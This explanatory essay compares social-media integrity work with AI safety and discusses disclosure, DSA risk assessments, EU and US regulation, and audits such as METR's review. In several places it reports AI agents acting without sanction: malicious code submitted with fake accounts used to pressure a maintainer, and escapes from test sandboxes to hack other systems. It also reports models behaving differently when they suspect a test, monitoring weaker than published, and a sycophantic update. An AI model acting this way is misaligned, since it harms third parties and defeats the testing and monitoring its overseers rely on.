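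The integrity worker's habits are useful here. Someone used to watching how often people post would also think to look at how long a teenager talks to a chatbot each night, and whether the hours are rising. But the integrity worker loses the help of other users. On a social platform, the person who receives an abusive message can report it, but a user who is happily absorbed in a chatbot has little reason to complain. The company has to watch the conversations itself, which means users lose some privacy.

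### Models that act and models that suspect a test

AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks with little supervision, can also harm people outside the conversation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests that July, though they caused no real-world harm. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Any integrity worker would recognize the fake accounts, though on a social platform they would normally be created by a user rather than by the product itself.

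Massachi made his comparison in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. We found no statements by him on AI from after 2024, although he may have made some on his website or Substack, so we don't know whether he would extend the comparison to AI agents.

The most serious difference is that an AI model can sometimes suspect it is being tested, while the ranking software behind a feed can't, which is why A/B tests work on a feed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it took a situation for a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that this belief had influenced a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43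 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

As cheema complained, the figures don't show how, or how much, the model's belief that it is being tested changes its behavior. This makes good results harder to interpret. Pogorelec's headline credits Mythos 5.2 with less "sandbox-breaking" (escaping a closed test environment). The model may have improved, but if it suspected a test there too, some of the improvement may be due to that suspicion.

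Integrity workers have experience with opponents who adapt, since spammers probe a filter and change their methods. But in Massachi's two comparisons, the opponent was separate from the system being tuned. The feed was complicated but passive, and users tried to get around it. A model that recognizes a test and acts differently is both the system being tuned and the opponent, and neither comparison prepares a team for that.

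A defender of Massachi could reply that the two fields can share methods without facing identical risks, and that he was comparing the work rather than the dangers. Someone who learned at Facebook to distrust flattering A/B test results, and to expect users to find loopholes, can still apply those lessons to a chatbot. Different things go wrong in private chats and with agents, but staff still have to set limits, look for patterns and revise what they built.

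The reply is less convincing for models that can distinguish an experiment from ordinary use, because even a careful reading of the results won't show how they behave the rest of the time. One way around this is to read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic has tried to do. Integrity workers would have to learn this skill from AI researchers.

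## What the Institute asks of AI companies and regulators

In August 2023, IDDP asked Massachi whether the public should have a say in how platforms design their algorithms. He answered that companies have power over people's lives and whole societies, and that this "power needs legitimacy". A company can earn it through an open process that people trust and that the company can defend. Otherwise, he said, the state will take the power back. At the time, lawyers and public relations staff, or a small group of engineers, usually made the decisions.

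Massachi was talking about social platforms, but his argument applies to AI companies with little change. The staff who decide how a chatbot answers a question about voting or self-harm affect millions of people who had no part in choosing them. But the argument mixes a moral claim that companies ought to justify their power with a prediction that governments will act against those that don't. The prediction depends on whether governments are able and willing to act.

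### Why a company's own process may not be enough

In his 2021 talk, Massachi described executives who set rules, let staff apply them, and then asked for different outcomes because they disliked the results. He thought this was wrong under every ethical tradition. By that standard, a company could publish all its rules and still fail if an executive can set them aside in private.

Companies can also end openness that they offered voluntarily. *Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) describes how social platforms once gave researchers large volumes of public data through voluntary programs, but have made that data increasingly inaccessible over the past decade. Anthropic's promise to pause was also voluntary, and the company dropped it. So Massachi's two sources of legitimacy are less separate than he made them sound. An open process probably needs to be required by law to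 stay open once it becomes embarrassing.

Massachi told the same audience that changing companies' incentives is part of a government's role, and that the United States had dealt with Standard Oil and had faced pollution before. He thought the main thing missing was the political will to use old solutions, a view he called "mostly correct". It is probably less correct for AI than for pollution, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with her own instruments, while most of the evidence about a feed or a model is on the company's servers.

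### How much harm, and what causes it

This is why the Institute's members put disclosure first. In *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* (Tech Policy Press), Jenn Louie and her coauthors reported that 77 percent of the Institute's experts ranked transparency about the scale and cause of harm as the most critical policy step toward a safer social internet. Trust and safety staff would produce much of this information, so they have a professional interest in ranking it highly. They also know better than most people what companies already measure but don't disclose.

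Many of the numbers a platform might publish cover neither scale nor cause. If it announces that it removed ten million hateful posts, the public still doesn't know how many people saw the posts it missed, or how those posts reached them. When the Berkman Klein Center (2024) shared the article, it highlighted a line about cause: if a platform's own recommendations produce most of the exposure to harmful content, "it doesn't matter" that the company is investing billions in mitigation. That is an overstatement, since exposure might be even higher without the spending, but the amount spent doesn't show where the exposure comes from.

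The Integrity Institute's *Global Transparency Audit*, published after Massachi had left the leadership, evaluated what platforms disclose, including their reports under the Digital Services Act. According to Zevo Health, which sells services to trust and safety teams, the gaps the audit identified include a lack of numbers on how well content moderation works.

The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* compares AI's rise to that of social media in the early 2000s and holds that many obstacles to "safe" AI are ones integrity workers have faced for years. If so, a chatbot company could make the same kind of disclosure. For example, it could report how many users had a conversation in which the model encouraged self-harm, and whether a new memory feature had made such conversations more common. When an update made its model sycophantic, OpenAI gave a good account of the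 cause, but it did so voluntarily.

### A risk assessment of one product

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to society (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35). What an assessment should cover was still unsettled when the law took effect for all platforms in February 2024. The Institute had spent six months on the question and published its answer in *On Risk Assessment and Mitigation for Algorithmic Systems*, written mainly for regulators and policymakers.

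The Institute wanted assessments to hold companies accountable for the harm their platforms do and to give them a reason to follow best practices in design. It also wanted the public to learn enough to protect people. An assessment therefore has to cover existing and potential harms, how the product's design and the company's governance enable or amplify them, and what the company does to understand and reduce them. The Integrity Institute's *Research* page summarizes the Institute's later recommendation that platforms assess the scale, cause and nature of each risk, so that they can justify their mitigations and make them more effective.

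The framework covers the algorithms of online platforms. The example below extends it to a companion chatbot, which goes beyond what the Institute published. The app and its numbers are imaginary.

Suppose the app has a million teenage users, and the harm in question is dependence. The assessors first describe its nature: some teenagers give up sleep and friends to keep talking to a character. To measure its scale, they count the teenagers who chat for more than three hours on most nights, and find 20,000, or 2 percent. Heavy use is only a stand-in for harm, because some of these teenagers may be lonely and better off for having something to talk to. The assessors should therefore also ask a sample of them how they sleep and whether they have tried to cut down.

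The cause is harder to establish. The app sends notifications in which the character tells the user that it misses them, and 70 percent of the long sessions start with one. Many of these teenagers would have opened the app anyway, so that figure doesn't show how much of the heavy use the notifications cause. To find out, the company turns them off for a random group. After three months, 1.2 percent of that group are heavy users, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Across the whole app, the difference comes to 8,000 teenagers, so the notifications cause about 40 percent of the heavy use.

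The assessors next examine governance. They find out who approved the notifications, what metric that person was trying to raise, and whether the safety staff could have refused. If the manager's bonus depends on how many users come back each day, the assessment should include that as part of the cause.

Finally, the assessors look at what the company already offers, a reminder to take a break that users can turn on. If 5 percent of the heavy users turn it on and it works for half of them, it helps 500 teenagers. Dropping the notifications would help sixteen times as many. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that only listed the reminder as a mitigation.

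Published assessments under the DSA have had much the same gap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that YouTube's assessment and audit refer to screen time limits and similar tools, but that the assessment doesn't cover whether they reduce the risk of behavioral addiction. According to documents released in US litigation, internal teams at TikTok believed time management tools would do little about harmful use by minors. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found long lists of mitigations in the DSA reports but almost no way to verify that they worked. The reports lacked baseline figures and any analysis of what would have happened otherwise, which the group without notifications provides in the example.

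The reports still have some value. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* notes that Meta involved many people across the company in assessing and measuring 122 risks, and discussed the limits of its mitigations for each problem area. Such work may change decisions inside a company even when outsiders learn little from the published version. It meets the Institute's first two goals better than its third, which was to inform the public.

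### What members have told governments

Massachi wrote in the Integrity Institute newsletter in November 2023 that members had "commented extensively" on US and EU proposals for regulating AI. He didn't name the proposals. The EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, would fit his description. So would the 34 questions about AI governance that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) put to the public in April 2023 (NTIA, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, 2024), though it is unclear whether members answered them.

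The Integrity Institute says its members responded on October 7, 2025 to the European Commission's consultation on the AI Act's transparency requirements. In 2026, four members (Theodora Skeadas, Leah Ferentinos, Rohit Poduval and Maggie Engler) wrote the Institute's *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US standards agency NIST and had asked the public about security considerations for AI agents.

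The EU rules in that consultation mostly concern telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something it made. That disclosure is more limited than the kind the Institute's experts ranked first. For example, a teenager who knows that her companion is an AI still can't find out how many other users have become dependent on it, or why.

### What regulators can now demand

The EU has gone further than labels. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, published in The Next Web that month, describes these powers. Evaluating a model directly is a large improvement on reading DSA reports, because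 the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's description of it.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the law, so the investigations may test how far the Commission's authority extends. Experience with platforms is a poor guide here. A regulator can usually wait for a new feed to launch, because it does little harm until users see it, but an agent can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it.

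The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. But Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

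The SAFE AI Act comes closest to settling who can inspect AI companies, because evaluators who work inside a company by law don't need its permission. For now, Massachi's prediction that the state will take back power has been more accurate in Europe than in his own country.

### What METR could see

Without such a law, outside examination of American AI companies depends largely on their cooperation. In one of the most informative examples so far, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

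METR (2026) published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That is weak reassurance, since capabilities keep growing. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

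The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It took someone with access to correct the overly favorable impression the public version gave, which is strong evidence that external audits are worth having. But the public still can't examine the withheld examples and has to trust METR's reading instead of Anthropic's. There can be good reasons to withhold such material, because details of how a monitor fails would help anyone who wanted to evade it.

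Staff at the imaginary companion app could turn off notifications for a random group and measure their effect. Anthropic can't measure misalignment this way because nobody can turn off a model's unintended aims as they would notifications, and a model may behave better when there are signs that it is being tested. A company can still use the Institute's framework to describe the harm from misalignment, its own governance and its safeguards. But its figure for scale, which the Institute's members wanted most, may be little more than an informed guess.

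The think tank interface warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimize what they already do while neglecting their responsibilities. An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access has some reason to be gentle. As a counterexample, METR criticized Anthropic's report in its review while agreeing with the report's conclusion, but one frank review doesn't show how other auditors would behave.

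As a remedy, interface proposes building audits around risk scenarios, so that people can compare results across years and platforms. An auditor could run the same scenario, such as a 15-year-old who keeps chatting past midnight, on several companion apps every year. A company would find this harder to steer than an audit whose questions it had helped choose.

The Integrity Institute's report for the European Digital Media Observatory, *Proposal for an Assessment of Risk Mitigations for Algorithmic Amplification of Disinformation*, bases its indicators partly on data that companies could open to outside researchers and partly on the platforms' own reporting. This mix is less independent than a full audit but easier to get. Where the two sources overlap, researchers can also check one against the other.

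### Former insiders and staff without power

Another reason for doubt is that the Institute's members learned their trade at the companies they advise governments about. They may take for granted things that a newcomer would question, such as that a company should run experiments on its users. A framework that measures harm by comparing two groups of teenagers, as in the example above, rests on this assumption.

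Massachi argued that the public debate lacked insiders. He told Talking Headways, in *Treating Social Media Like a City*, that outsiders had no access to the companies' data and experiments, so they discussed content moderation in far more "primitive" terms than his colleagues at Facebook had. He was also willing to consider changes that many insiders would dislike, including antitrust action and treating platforms as public utilities. Allen and Massachi conceded in their founding letter that other perspectives also mattered, and they named privacy, market power and moderators' working conditions as other concerns.

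That is a reasonable defense of listening to insiders, but not of listening only to them. A regulator who wants to know whether a mitigation will work should probably ask an integrity worker. But the people who bear the remaining harm should judge whether it is acceptable, and having worked at Facebook gives nobody special authority on that question.

The Institute's members also want companies to invest in integrity staff. In his 2023 email to foundations, which he published in the Integrity Institute newsletter, Massachi wrote that "empowering integrity professionals" across the technology industry would encourage responsible design. Empowering them takes more than hiring them, because a company can hire safety staff and then ignore them, fire them, or reward its other teams for results that undo their work. The respondent at Massachi's 2021 talk pointed out that companies had already fired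 people who worked on integrity and ethics.

A regulator therefore learns little from the number of safety staff. It would learn more from knowing how often they objected to a launch, how often the company went ahead anyway, and who made the decision. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety staff sometimes win, but one case can't show how often. Mehta and colleagues suggested that companies include what they know about AI's unresolved risks in their transparency reports, and a count of overruled objections would fit well in the same reports.

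A company is unlikely to volunteer that count, so outsiders may learn of the objections only if employees can safely report them. In 2021, Massachi called for stronger whistleblower laws. He said that workers at Facebook and Google were terrified of speaking out because they knew how far those companies reached into their lives, and that Boeing was much easier to expose because it isn't on people's phones.
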